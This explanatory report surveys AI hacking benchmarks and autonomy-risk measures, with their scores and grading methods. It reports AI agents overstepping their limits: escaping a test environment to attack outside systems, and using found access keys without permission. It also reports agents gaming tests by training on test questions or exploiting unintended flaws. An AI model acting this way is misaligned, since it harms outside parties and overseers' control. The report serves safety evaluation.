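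A grader inside the target's container checks for eight kinds of damage, such as an unavailable website or an unauthorised administrator login, and any one of them counts as success. This makes the test more realistic than a search for a flag, but an agent can also pass by a route the researchers didn't intend. In one run, an agent ignored the flaw described in its instructions and got into a payroll system through an easier one.

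The scores were far below 87%. According to the paper's results section, the best agents, using GPT-4o and up to five attempts per flaw, exploited 13% of the flaws without a description and 25% with one. The abstract gives only "up to 13%", and the introduction gives that figure for agents that had a description. *CyberEvolver* (2026), which collects published scores, lists nothing above 12.5% for the original study. Whichever figure is right, the same laboratory got a much lower success rate when it took flaws systematically from a fixed period and graded the attempts automatically. The model, the agents and the mix of software also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection, but it supports Rohlf's complaint about generalising from the first 15 flaws.

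CVE-Bench also showed that skill at puzzles did not automatically transfer to real applications. The agent Stanford built for Cybench had a success rate of only 2.5% when given a description and five attempts. Zhu and colleagues explain that it was designed for tasks with a clear target, while an attacker has to explore a real application before knowing what to try.

These low scores lasted about a year. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% in February 2026, according to *CyberEvolver*, and the newsletter The Aggregate Digest lists GPT-5.5 at 93.1%. Scores from different versions of the benchmark may not be directly comparable, because version 2.0 corrected weaknesses in the grading and version 2.1 replaced one of the accepted forms of damage. The 90% is for the original version.

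### Finding, attacking and repairing

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a project led from Stanford, tests both attack and defense, because a test that only rewards attacks cannot show whether a model would help defenders more than attackers. It sets three tasks for each of 40 flaws in 25 software systems. In Detect, the agent has to find a flaw without being told what it is. In Exploit, it receives a description of the flaw and has to produce a working attack. In Patch, it has to repair the code.

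One of the systems is Lunary, a platform for AI developers, which lacked a permission check, so one customer could delete another customer's project. A successful Patch run added one condition to one line of code. The evaluator then confirmed that the attack failed and the rest of the application still worked.

The Detect task is harder to grade because an agent might find any flaw. The evaluator runs the agent's attack on the current software and on versions in which the researchers have repaired a known flaw. If the attack works on the current version but fails on a repaired one, it must depend on the repaired flaw. An attack that visibly disrupts the running system also counts. An agent that finds a real but unlisted flaw may get no credit.

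Every flaw had earned somebody a bug bounty, a reward that an organisation pays outsiders for reporting security problems. The rewards ranged from $10 to $30,485. Each agent had up to three attempts at each task.

| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch | Value of patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% | $13,862 |
| Codex CLI (o3-high) | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% | $14,152 |
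| Codex CLI (o4-mini) | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% | $14,422 |
| Custom agent (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% | $11,285 |
| Custom agent (GPT-4.1) | 0.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% | $4,420 |
| Custom agent (Gemini 2.5) | 2.5% | 40.0% | 45.0% | $3,832 |
| Custom agent (DeepSeek-R1) | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50.0% | $4,318 |
| Custom agent (o3-high) | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% | $3,216 |

The first three agents are commercial coding products, and all three repaired flaws much more often than they exploited them. The models alone don't explain this gap, because two of them performed differently in the custom agent. OpenAI's o3-high patched 90% of the flaws when run in Codex CLI and 35% in the custom agent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was better at repair than attack in Claude Code, but slightly better at attack in the custom agent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the products' file-editing tools help with repairs but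 not much with exploits. Refusals may also have lowered the attack scores of the Codex agents, which declined on safety grounds 14.1% of the time with o3-high and 11.2% with o4-mini. The other agents almost never refused.

The Patch scores also use a looser standard of success. A patch passes if it blocks the one attack the researchers wrote and the available tests still run. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some patches may leave part of the flaw open or break something the tests don't cover.

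Bounty prices roughly show how much the organisations cared about each flaw, which a plain success rate does not. Codex CLI with o4-mini patched 36 flaws, 90% of the total, but these were worth only $14,422, less than half of the largest single bounty, and most of the available money went unearned. The headline totals of $69,508 for patches and $9,700 for detection combine the earnings of all eight agents, so they count the same bounty again each time another agent earned it. No single agent earned close to either total.

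In 2025, agents were weakest at detecting flaws, and the best one found five out of 40. When Zhang and colleagues told the agents which general category of weakness to look for, the value of the flaws they detected rose from $9,700 to $18,705. There are fewer than 1,000 such categories, so an attacker or defender with enough computing power could try each in turn.

### CyberGym

With only 40 tasks, a score of 17.5% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. CyberGym, the Berkeley benchmark, reduces that to about 2 points by using 1,507 flaws from 188 software projects. Wang and colleagues could build it at this scale because the flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds random inputs to open-source programs and records which ones cause crashes. For each flaw, the service had already stored an input that triggers it and checked when the developers fixed it.

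The agent receives the code from before the fix and a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long. The median project has 1,117 files and 387,491 lines of code. The agent has to produce an input that makes the program crash because of the described flaw. It can run its attempts, see what happens and try again.

To check an answer, the evaluator runs the input on the versions of the program from before and after the fix. The input passes only if it crashes the earlier version but not the later one, because an input that crashes both has triggered something other than the target flaw. Both versions contain sanitizers, extra checks that stop a program with an error report as soon as it misuses its memory.

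The benchmark has four levels of help. The agent gets no description of the flaw at level 0 and gets one at level 1, which is the standard task. Level 2 adds the location of the crash, and level 3 adds the developers' fix. GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the flaws at level 0 and about 9% at level 1, and did considerably better at levels 2 and 3. Level 3 resembles the situation of an attacker who studies a published fix to learn how to attack systems that haven't installed it.

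At launch, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.9% on the full set without extended reasoning. GPT-5 scored 22.0% on a random subset of 300 tasks with extended reasoning, compared with 7.7% with minimal reasoning. Agents mostly solved tasks where the known input that triggers the flaw was short. They solved only around 10% of tasks with an input longer than 100 bytes, which made up about two-thirds of the benchmark.

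Different agents also solved different tasks. Four scaffolds running GPT-4.1 had similar scores, but together they solved 18.4% of the tasks, nearly twice the best individual result. A single agent's score therefore understated what someone could already do by running several.

Scores were much higher by April 2026. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. The model's system card reports a score of 0.83 on all 1,507 tasks, with one attempt at each. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.67 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.65. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* gives more precise figures of 83.1% for Mythos Preview and 66.6% for Opus 4.6.

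| Benchmark | Best score at launch | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 17.5% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024) | 100% on 35 of the 40 tasks (Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026) |
| CVE-Bench | 13% or 25%, depending on the setting (GPT-4o, 2025) | 93.1% (GPT-5.5, 2026) |
| CyberGym | 22.0% on 300 tasks (GPT-5, 2025) | 83.1% on all tasks (Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026) |

Berkeley and Anthropic used different scaffolds and budgets, so part of the rise on CyberGym comes from better elicitation. Later models may also have seen more of the answers in training. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in success rates between flaws disclosed before and after each model's training data ended, but the newest flaw in the set dates from April 2025, so nobody can repeat that comparison on a model trained on later data. Still, neither explanation seems large enough to account for the rise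 from 20% to 83%, particularly since scores on the other benchmarks also rose.

Anthropic's best models solved every Cybench task the company ran, in every trial, so it no longer considers the benchmark informative about them. It regards CyberGym and work on real code as better measures. Scores on CyberGym had reached 83%, which left some room to measure improvement, though perhaps not for long. In a June 2026 review of the public evidence, Epoch AI described the next model, Claude Mythos 5, as a modest improvement on cyber benchmarks. It also noted the argument that GPT-5.5 already performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of them.

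### What a crash proves

Reproducing a crash takes skill because the agent has to work out how data travels from the program's entry point to the faulty code, then construct an input that passes every check along the way. Human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report, according to earlier research cited by Wang and colleagues. An agent that can do this in most cases would be very useful to a maintainer who has to decide which reports are genuine.

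Attackers usually want to control a program or steal data, and a crash may not let them do either. Sanitizers make a crash even weaker evidence of a usable attack, because they stop the program at errors that an ordinary copy might survive. CyberGym also leaves out the defences around a real system and has nobody watching for intrusions. Its flaws are nearly all memory errors in C and C++ programs, so a high score is little evidence of how well a model handles permission flaws, like the one in Lunary, or weak cryptography.

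Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced two-thirds of CyberGym's flaws, but when Anthropic asked it to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. ExploitGym, another project led from Berkeley and the subject of Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026), tests whether models can build such exploits.

The standard task also tells the agent what to look for, so it doesn't test whether the agent could find a flaw that nobody knows about. Wang and colleagues have unusually direct evidence on this question, some of it accidental. While trying to reproduce old flaws, agents produced 759 inputs that also crashed the repaired versions. Of these, 35 still crashed the latest release. After removing duplicates and tracing the causes by hand, the researchers identified nine previously unknown flaws, which had been in the software for an average of at least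 969 days. They also found 18 cases in which the developers' original fix was incomplete.

The researchers then had two models search the latest versions of 431 projects without a description of any flaw. GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes, which revealed seven new flaws, and GPT-5 caused 56, which revealed 22. Both models found four of the same flaws, so the search added 25 and brought the total to 34. The researchers reported all 34 to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed ten by the time of writing.

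Google's service already tests these projects continuously, so the agents found flaws that years of automated testing had missed. That is stronger evidence of practical ability than any success rate on old flaws. Wang and colleagues also argue that CyberGym is a reliable proxy for real-world skill because GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1 both on the benchmark and in the open search, but two models are too few to establish that. The open search also depended on people to decide which of the 72 crashes were new flaws and which were duplicates or harmless.

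*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a successor benchmark, tests more of this work. It uses 920 real flaws from 139 projects, and agents must discover each flaw, produce an input that triggers it, and write the repair.

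## Tests of how far an agent gets from a software flaw to a working attack

An agent can pass CyberGym by crashing the program, but an attacker needs to control what the program does after the error. To get that control, the attacker usually first gains some ability to read or change the program's memory, then widens that ability, gets past the software's built-in defences, and finally makes the machine run code of their choosing. Much of this depends on how the program arranges its memory while running, which is hard to work out from the source code.

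Two studies from May 2026 measured whether agents can turn a software flaw into a working attack. According to Epoch AI, they showed how far Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of GPT-5.5 at building exploits, a gap that may not have appeared in older tests because both models scored near the maximum.

### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) turns repaired flaws into 898 tasks: 520 involve ordinary programs, 185 involve V8 (the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and related browsers) and 193 involve the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the developers' fix. It has one attempt and two hours.

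To succeed, an agent must capture a flag that it can read only by running code with privileges it isn't supposed to have, and it must do so through the assigned flaw. A second AI agent reads the record of the run and judges whether the attack used that flaw or an easier one. In the main experiment, the researchers switched off standard defences, such as randomising where a program keeps things in memory. They then switched the defences on and reran each agent on the tasks it had solved.

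| Model | Flags captured | Successes | Ordinary programs | Browser engine | Linux kernel | Successes with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 107 | 38 | 12 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
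| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview succeeded on 17.5% of the tasks in ExploitGym. Unlike Cybench, ExploitGym has no working solution for most of its tasks, and some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. All the runs in the study, including some longer ones, solved a combined 239 tasks.

Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 37 successes but only 16 flags, because GPT-5.5 more often broke in through a flaw other than the assigned one. The success count is more useful for judging how serious a particular flaw is, while the flag count is more useful for judging the risk of a break-in by any route. In the kernel, which Wang and colleagues consider the hardest of the three targets, GPT-5.5 led 22 to 12.

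Some agents scored low because they gave up. Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6, and the records show that it often stopped early after deciding that the flaw could not be exploited. It averaged 14 minutes per task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. More time helped only some models. With the limit extended to six hours, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours.

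With defences on, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45. It kept 17 of its 38 in the browser engine but only 25 of its 107 in ordinary programs. The overall drop probably overstates the defences' effect, because an agent that solves a task once won't always solve it again, and the researchers did not report a second run with defences off for comparison. They also didn't try the remaining 741 tasks with defences on, so 45 is a minimum.

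### ExploitBench

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) covers fewer flaws but measures each in more detail. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley are at Carnegie Mellon University, and Brumley also works for the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd. They chose 41 flaws in V8 and left all of its normal defences on, including a sandbox that confines the damage from a flaw to a limited region of memory.

The tests divide the route from flaw to attack into 16 steps, grouped in five tiers. The lowest tier has two steps, running the repaired function and running the repaired lines. The second has three, for different kinds of evidence that the submission triggers the flaw. The third has four steps for control inside the sandbox, and the fourth has five for reading and writing memory outside it. The highest tier has two steps, redirecting the program and running arbitrary code.

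A software grader checks every step. To test whether an agent can read memory, for example, the grader puts a random number in memory and checks whether the agent's program returns it. The grader runs this test three times, each with a different memory layout, and gives credit only if the program succeeds every time. This prevents an agent from getting credit by copying an address it saw earlier. In 615 runs, agents submitted 429 programs with such fixed addresses, and none earned credit.

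Each model had three runs per flaw, with up to 300 turns in each. A turn is one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. The table counts the flaws on which a model reached each tier in at least one run, with the last tier split into its two steps. Every model used the same plain scaffold in the main setting. The coached setting added prompts for agents that had stalled or stopped early. The researchers tested only GPT-5.5 in a third setting, which used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex.

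| Model and setting | Reached flawed code | Triggered flaw | Control inside sandbox | Memory access outside it | Redirected program | Full code execution | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, main | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | 18 | $204 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, coached | 41 | 38 | 37 | 27 | 16 | 16 | $299 |
| GPT-5.5, main | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | $51 |
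| GPT-5.5, coached | 41 | 32 | 22 | 1 | 0 | 0 | $67 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 41 | 31 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | $10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, main | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, main | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, main | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.81 |

GPT-5.5's main row shows why it is useful to score each step. The model triggered 27 of the 41 flaws, gained some control inside the sandbox on 13, got outside it on two, and never reached full code execution. If the test had looked only for crashes, GPT-5.5 would have seemed fairly close to Mythos Preview, which triggered 37 flaws. Scored only on code execution, it would have had zero to Mythos Preview's 18, level with Claude Haiku 4.5, which triggered just five flaws. Readers can learn very little from the first column, the number of flaws triggered, because in this study the agent receives the developers' fix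 and can see from it where the flaw is.

The sandbox also contained Mythos Preview on 14 of the 35 flaws where the model had gained control inside it. The model escaped on the other 21, a rate of 60%, compared with 15% (two of 13) for GPT-5.5. Lee and Brumley write that Mythos Preview went from one tier to the next almost every time, but they calculate this only from the 21 flaws on which it escaped, so the result is circular.

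With Codex, GPT-5.5 achieved full code execution on one flaw, in one run that cost $17.80. In the main setting, the model had already reached every step but the last on the same flaw, so Codex raised the top score by one step. Coaching had larger effects on the earlier steps. It raised the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox from 13 to 22, but lowered Gemini's from 16 to 8, partly because more of Gemini's runs ended in connection failures.

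*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of the two benchmarks, gives slightly different totals from the paper published a week earlier. It counts 21 flaws for Mythos Preview by combining the main and coached runs. It also reports that the only other model to reach code execution did so on two flaws, using a proprietary scaffold, whereas the earlier paper reports one.

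### Where the two studies disagree

With defences on, Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 44% of the V8 flaws in ExploitBench and on 9% of those in ExploitGym (17 of 185). Since the model and the software are the same, most of the gap must come from the design of the tests. ExploitBench gives the agent the fix and takes the best of three runs. Its flaws are also more likely to be exploitable because they come from a public collection of V8 exploits, while many of ExploitGym's come from automated testing and may not be exploitable. Neither percentage shows how often the model can break into browsers in general.

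Lee and Brumley object to pass/fail scoring because it can't distinguish an agent that only causes crashes from one that nearly completes an attack. Wang and colleagues accept that their score leaves out partial progress, but it lets them compare browsers, kernels and ordinary programs on one scale, while ExploitBench covers only V8. They also have far more tasks, so their results are more precise. The margin of error on 157 out of 898 is about 2.5 percentage points, compared with about 15 on 18 out of 41. Graded scoring better shows what a model still can't do, and the larger benchmark is better for ranking models that can already complete some attacks.

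The studies also limit effort differently. Lee and Brumley count turns because a two-hour limit penalises a model whose provider happens to be slow that day. They point out that the number of turns in ExploitGym varied about eightfold between models under the same time limit. Most of that spread arose because Claude Opus 4.7, which took the fewest turns, quit early. The models' calls per minute varied by a factor of about 2.6, from 2.1 to 5.4. This is still a problem for comparing the two leaders, since GPT-5.5 worked almost twice as fast as Mythos Preview. But turns aren't equal units either, because some models write about three times as much per turn as others. A turn limit also ignores time and money, both of which would matter to an attacker, and a Mythos run cost four times as much as one with GPT-5.5.

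The third dispute is over the use of an AI judge, which Lee and Brumley argue adds bias and error that fixed checks avoid. In ExploitGym the judge only decides whether the agent used the assigned flaw, since the flag already proves that it broke in. When two of the researchers checked 58 runs by hand, the judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with them on all 58 and the judge based on Claude agreed on 56. In both disagreements, the Claude judge had wrongly approved an attack that used an unrelated flaw. It was also the only judge for the Mythos Preview runs. If it made that mistake at the same rate there (2 in 28), about five of the 157 successes would be wrong, which is too few to change the ranking.

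Fixed checks also have drawbacks. ExploitBench rejects attacks that work only some of the time or that end in a way the grader does not recognise. Lee and Brumley say the checks on the upper steps run on the unrepaired engine, so it is unclear whether an attack through a different old flaw would pass.

### Who ran the tests, and on what terms

Seven of ExploitGym's 16 authors work for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The paper states that the academic authors developed the design and methods, while the companies commented on the design, arranged access to their models and helped run some experiments. Cheng and colleagues say that Anthropic ran the trials of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. They also say that all models had identical prompts, but the paper reports that Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions.

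Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's and Anthropic's trusted-access programmes, which turn off the filters around a model but not the refusals it learned in training. GPT-5.4 still refused 36 times. When the researchers turned OpenAI's normal filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked 88% of the runs before the agent had done anything, and the rest made no progress towards an attack. The 120 successes therefore measure what the model can do without the filters. An ordinary customer using the standard prompt would have got none of them, though nobody in the experiment tried to get around the filters.

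The terms of ExploitBench are harder to establish. Lee and Brumley say that they had access to Mythos Preview under a collaboration agreement and that Anthropic provided credits but had no involvement in the measurements. Cheng and colleagues say that Anthropic ran all the Claude models and passed the results and transcripts to the authors, who verified them. The two statements can't both be fully right. The conflict is less worrying than it would be if a judge had graded the attacks, because ExploitBench uses fixed checks and anyone who has a submitted attack can grade it again. But the public transcripts cover only the publicly available models, so outsiders can't regrade the most important result, Mythos Preview's. Lee and Brumley reached the other eight models through their general interfaces, and filters may have lowered some of those scores.

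### From one flaw to a network

Both studies give the agent a flaw and end once the agent has exploited it. David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, tested the earlier step of finding the flaw. They gave three models the files that contained six flaws linked to Mythos Preview, without saying what was wrong. GPT-5.5 identified the right flaw in five of 18 attempts, and usually failed because it settled early on another plausible problem. The model listed as Claude Opus 4.7 did so once, but its technical identifier belongs to a Claude Opus 4 release from May 2025, so that score doesn't measure the newer model's ability. The agents had at most 20 turns per stage, which probably lowered their scores.

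*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Fudan University in Shanghai, tests agents on the steps after the first break-in. One part has 110 flaws, 18 of them not previously public, in 15 web applications. The other simulates eight company networks with 156 machines, 113 of them decoys that lead nowhere. Some networks have antivirus software or an AI defender that reacts to suspicious activity. Governments also run simulated networks, but other researchers can use this set.

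Agents had up to 150 steps for a web application and 500 for a network, with a two-hour limit on both. Software checked for evidence of success, such as a random string that the agent could only have read from the application's database, or a marker file left on a machine it had taken over. GPT-5.5, running in Codex, came first in both parts.

| GPT-5.5 in Codex | Web applications | Networks |
|---|---|---|
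| Average of three attempts, no hints | 16.1% | 31.7% |
| Solved in at least one of three attempts, no hints | 28.2% | 43.9% |
| Average of three attempts, most detailed hints | 33.0% | 46.3% |

Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 14.5% on the web applications and 15.0% on the networks. The network average excludes 12 runs that the model refused to continue.

Results varied widely between attempts. GPT-5.5 found 31 of the web flaws over three attempts, but only 17 of them more than once. It found 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page and 11% of those six away. In the networks, agents spent much of their effort on decoys, and after taking over a machine they often failed to search it for passwords to the next one. They also set off traps that would have alerted a real defender. Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents could not yet reliably carry out an attack from start to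 finish. However, GPT-5.5 did find a previously unknown flaw that was not one of the planned targets, in ComfyUI, a widely used program for building AI image workflows.

### Later scores and evidence from real software

The gap between the restricted model and the public ones did not last long. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2. KrASIA reports that Z.ai had not changed the base model, so the gain came from further training. Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. These percentages may include credit for partial progress, so they can't safely be compared with 18 flaws out of 41. GLM-5.3 also completed 130 ExploitGym tasks with a six-hour limit.

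GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Mythos 5 at 83.8%, but Mythos 5 did better when the task was to build an attack. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) likewise places GLM-5.3 first on CyberGym but behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench. All of these are Z.ai's own figures. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also used ExploitBench in an assessment that rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability as similar to Claude Opus 4.6's.

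In a November 2026 survey in *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic on flaws in browser engines. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. Across twelve security benchmarks, they estimate that open-weight models match the scores of closed models about eight months later.

In their survey, Lbath and colleagues treat benchmarks only as supporting evidence, because people have prepared the targets. They rate AI systems mainly by what they have done on real software, on a scale from A0 (no contribution) to A5 (choosing targets and working for long periods alone). At A4, an agent completes a task on a given target without human help. They conclude that by October 2025 agents had reached A4 for finding, confirming and repairing flaws, and they put only a few cases at A5. In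 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating used a previously unknown flaw to leave their test environment and attacked outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The incident is much stronger evidence of ability than any benchmark score, and it shows that such a test can itself cause harm.

AI agents did most of the survey's reading and scoring, drawing on a collection of 53,057 sources. When two authors independently scored 16 entries, they agreed with the autonomy level the agents had assigned on ten. They then clarified the rules, had the agents score everything again, and agreed on 15 of 16. They could see the agents' answers during this second check, so it is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears.

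Lbath and colleagues also looked for effects in public records. New entries in the CVE catalogue rose from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same period of 2026. Fewer than 3% of the 2026 entries name an AI system as the finder, though most entries don't name any tool. Attacks did not come sooner after a flaw was published. Among flaws that the US government lists as exploited within 90 days of publication, the median delay before listing was between two and five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Attackers may not yet be using AI systems widely, or the catalogues may miss the attacks that use them.

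## General agent benchmarks used as signs of autonomy risk

Autonomy risk is the risk that an AI system could do harm through long, unsupervised action, for example by carrying out AI research or copying itself to other machines. Some researchers test self-replication directly, but developers have mostly looked for signs of autonomy risk in benchmarks of ordinary computer work. They reason that an agent that can't repair software or train a small model can't do much damage on its own.

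Universities built most of these benchmarks, usually to find out how useful agents were.

| Benchmark | Made by | What the agent has to do | Early best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (2023) | Princeton University and the University of Chicago | Fix a reported problem in a real software project | 2.0% |
| WebArena (2023) | Carnegie Mellon University | Run errands on working copies of websites, such as a shop or a forum | 14.4% |
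| OSWorld (2024) | University of Hong Kong and partners | Use desktop programs through the screen, mouse and keyboard | 12.2% |
| MLAgentBench (2023) | Stanford University | Improve a machine-learning program by at least 10% | 37.5% |
| MLE-bench (2024) | OpenAI | Win medals in 75 past contests from the website Kaggle | 16.9% |
| PaperBench (2025) | OpenAI | Reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch | 21.0% |
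| PostTrainBench (2026) | Research groups in Tübingen, with the company Thoughtful Lab | Train a raw language model to do well on a given test | 23.2% |

### Repairing software and using computers

Each SWE-bench task comes from a reported problem that developers later fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to edit the code to fix the problem. Hidden tests check that the problem is gone and that nothing else has broken.

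SWE-bench became a risk measure through OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling severe risks. The framework rated models on "Model Autonomy", and the ability to do software engineering autonomously was a key part of the Medium level. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the original benchmark underestimated models' abilities because some tasks were vague and some tests rejected correct fixes. Such an underestimate could lead a company to miss a danger, so OpenAI had 93 software developers check 1,699 tasks and published 500 of the sound ones as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 16% of the original tasks and 33.2% of the new set.

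By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, and OpenAI stopped reporting results on it. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), about 82 of the 500 tasks still had serious flaws, so the leading models were close to the highest score a model could expect to earn honestly. Every leading model OpenAI checked could also recite details of some tasks or their solutions from memory. OpenAI now recommends the newer SWE-bench Pro.

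WebArena and OSWorld test whether an agent can use software made for people. Humans complete about 78% of the tasks in WebArena and 72% in OSWorld. In January 2025 OpenAI reported that its computer-using agent scored 58.1% on WebArena and 38.1% on OSWorld. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OSWorld 2.0 has different tasks, so these scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. OpenAI presents the new scores as evidence of a better product. Safety frameworks have relied more on tests of coding and machine learning.

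### Machine-learning work

Tests of machine-learning work are more closely tied to autonomy risk, since an agent that could improve AI models might speed up the development of its own successors. MLAgentBench and MLE-bench cover fairly contained problems with a numerical score. PaperBench is more demanding because the agent has to write and run all the code for a published study. On three of its papers, people who had or were working towards a PhD in machine learning scored about 41% after 48 hours.

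*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) tests how well an agent can carry out the whole of post-training, the stage in which a developer takes a newly trained model that can continue a text and trains it further to make it a good assistant. The agent gets one of four small base models, which have not been post-trained, along with one of seven tests to prepare it for, internet access, and ten hours on a single Nvidia H100 processor. It can choose its own data and methods, but may not train on the test questions or submit a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and the models it trained scored a weighted average of 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the versions post-trained by their own developers.

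Much of the rise from 7.5% to 23.2% seems to have come from teaching models to answer in the expected format. When Rank and colleagues simply added a few worked examples to the prompt, the untreated models' score rose to 18.1%. Under the benchmark's weights, about 35% of Opus 4.6's gain came from function calling, in which a model writes a correctly formatted request to another program. Another 24% came from a multiple-choice science test, where the average rose from 8.5% to 25.5%, about what random guessing would give. Agents still sometimes beat the professionals on a narrow target. One raised Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version, but Google had trained its version for general use.

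Scores have since improved. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol raised the score of one of the four models from 4.5% before post-training to 36.5%, closing about 79% of the gap to the official version's 44.8%. The best agent in the original study closed 36% of the gap across all four models. On creative writing, the model trained by GPT-5.6 Sol still scored only 13.6%, compared with 49.2% for the official version. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems designed to raise PostTrainBench scores and describes a way to generate similar tasks for training agents. An agent trained on such tasks may score well without being any better at the rest of AI research.

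Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or downloading a finished model. Others found access keys to a paid AI service and used them without permission to generate training data. This unauthorized use is arguably a more direct sign of autonomy risk than any of the scores.

### How developers have used the scores

OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several tests for its Medium autonomy level and warned that it covered only a narrow part of that level. In January 2025, o3-mini became the first OpenAI model to reach that level, and it solved 61% of SWE-bench Verified with tools. That April, OpenAI replaced the autonomy category with one for AI self-improvement. A model counts as High in this category if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. No benchmark measures that effect, so OpenAI used SWE-bench Verified,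 MLE-bench and PaperBench as partial evidence when it rated GPT-5 below High in August 2025.

OpenAI still assesses self-improvement but has changed at least some of the evidence it uses. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a November 2026 system card that has sections on AI self-improvement threats and an "OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index". Judging by its name, the index appears to be a version of Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into a single measure of general ability.

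Anthropic treated a success rate above 50% on the longer tasks in SWE-bench Verified as a warning sign. These were the tasks that OpenAI's checkers had estimated would take a developer more than an hour. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 solved an average of 16.6 of the 42 tasks that Anthropic ran, or 40%. A score above 50% would have prompted Anthropic to study more closely whether the model was near a more serious threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. By February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests of this kind. The company then relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees rather than a test that outsiders could repeat. None of the 16 thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months.

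Fixed thresholds like Anthropic's are unusual. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the frameworks of 12 companies and found that thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", without a measurable condition. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Under such a framework, a company has to do very little when its model gets a high benchmark score.

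### Whether general skill predicts dangerous skill

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) gives a good statistical reason to treat ordinary benchmarks as risk signals. Ren and colleagues applied principal component analysis to many models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They used the weighted combination of scores that best captures the differences between models as a measure of general ability. Many safety benchmarks correlated closely with this measure, and hazardous knowledge, as tested by WMDP, also rose with it.

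Ren and colleagues wanted to stop companies from presenting general gains in capability as progress in safety. Their correlations also imply that a model that is better at most tasks is probably better at dangerous ones too, including some that nobody has thought to test.

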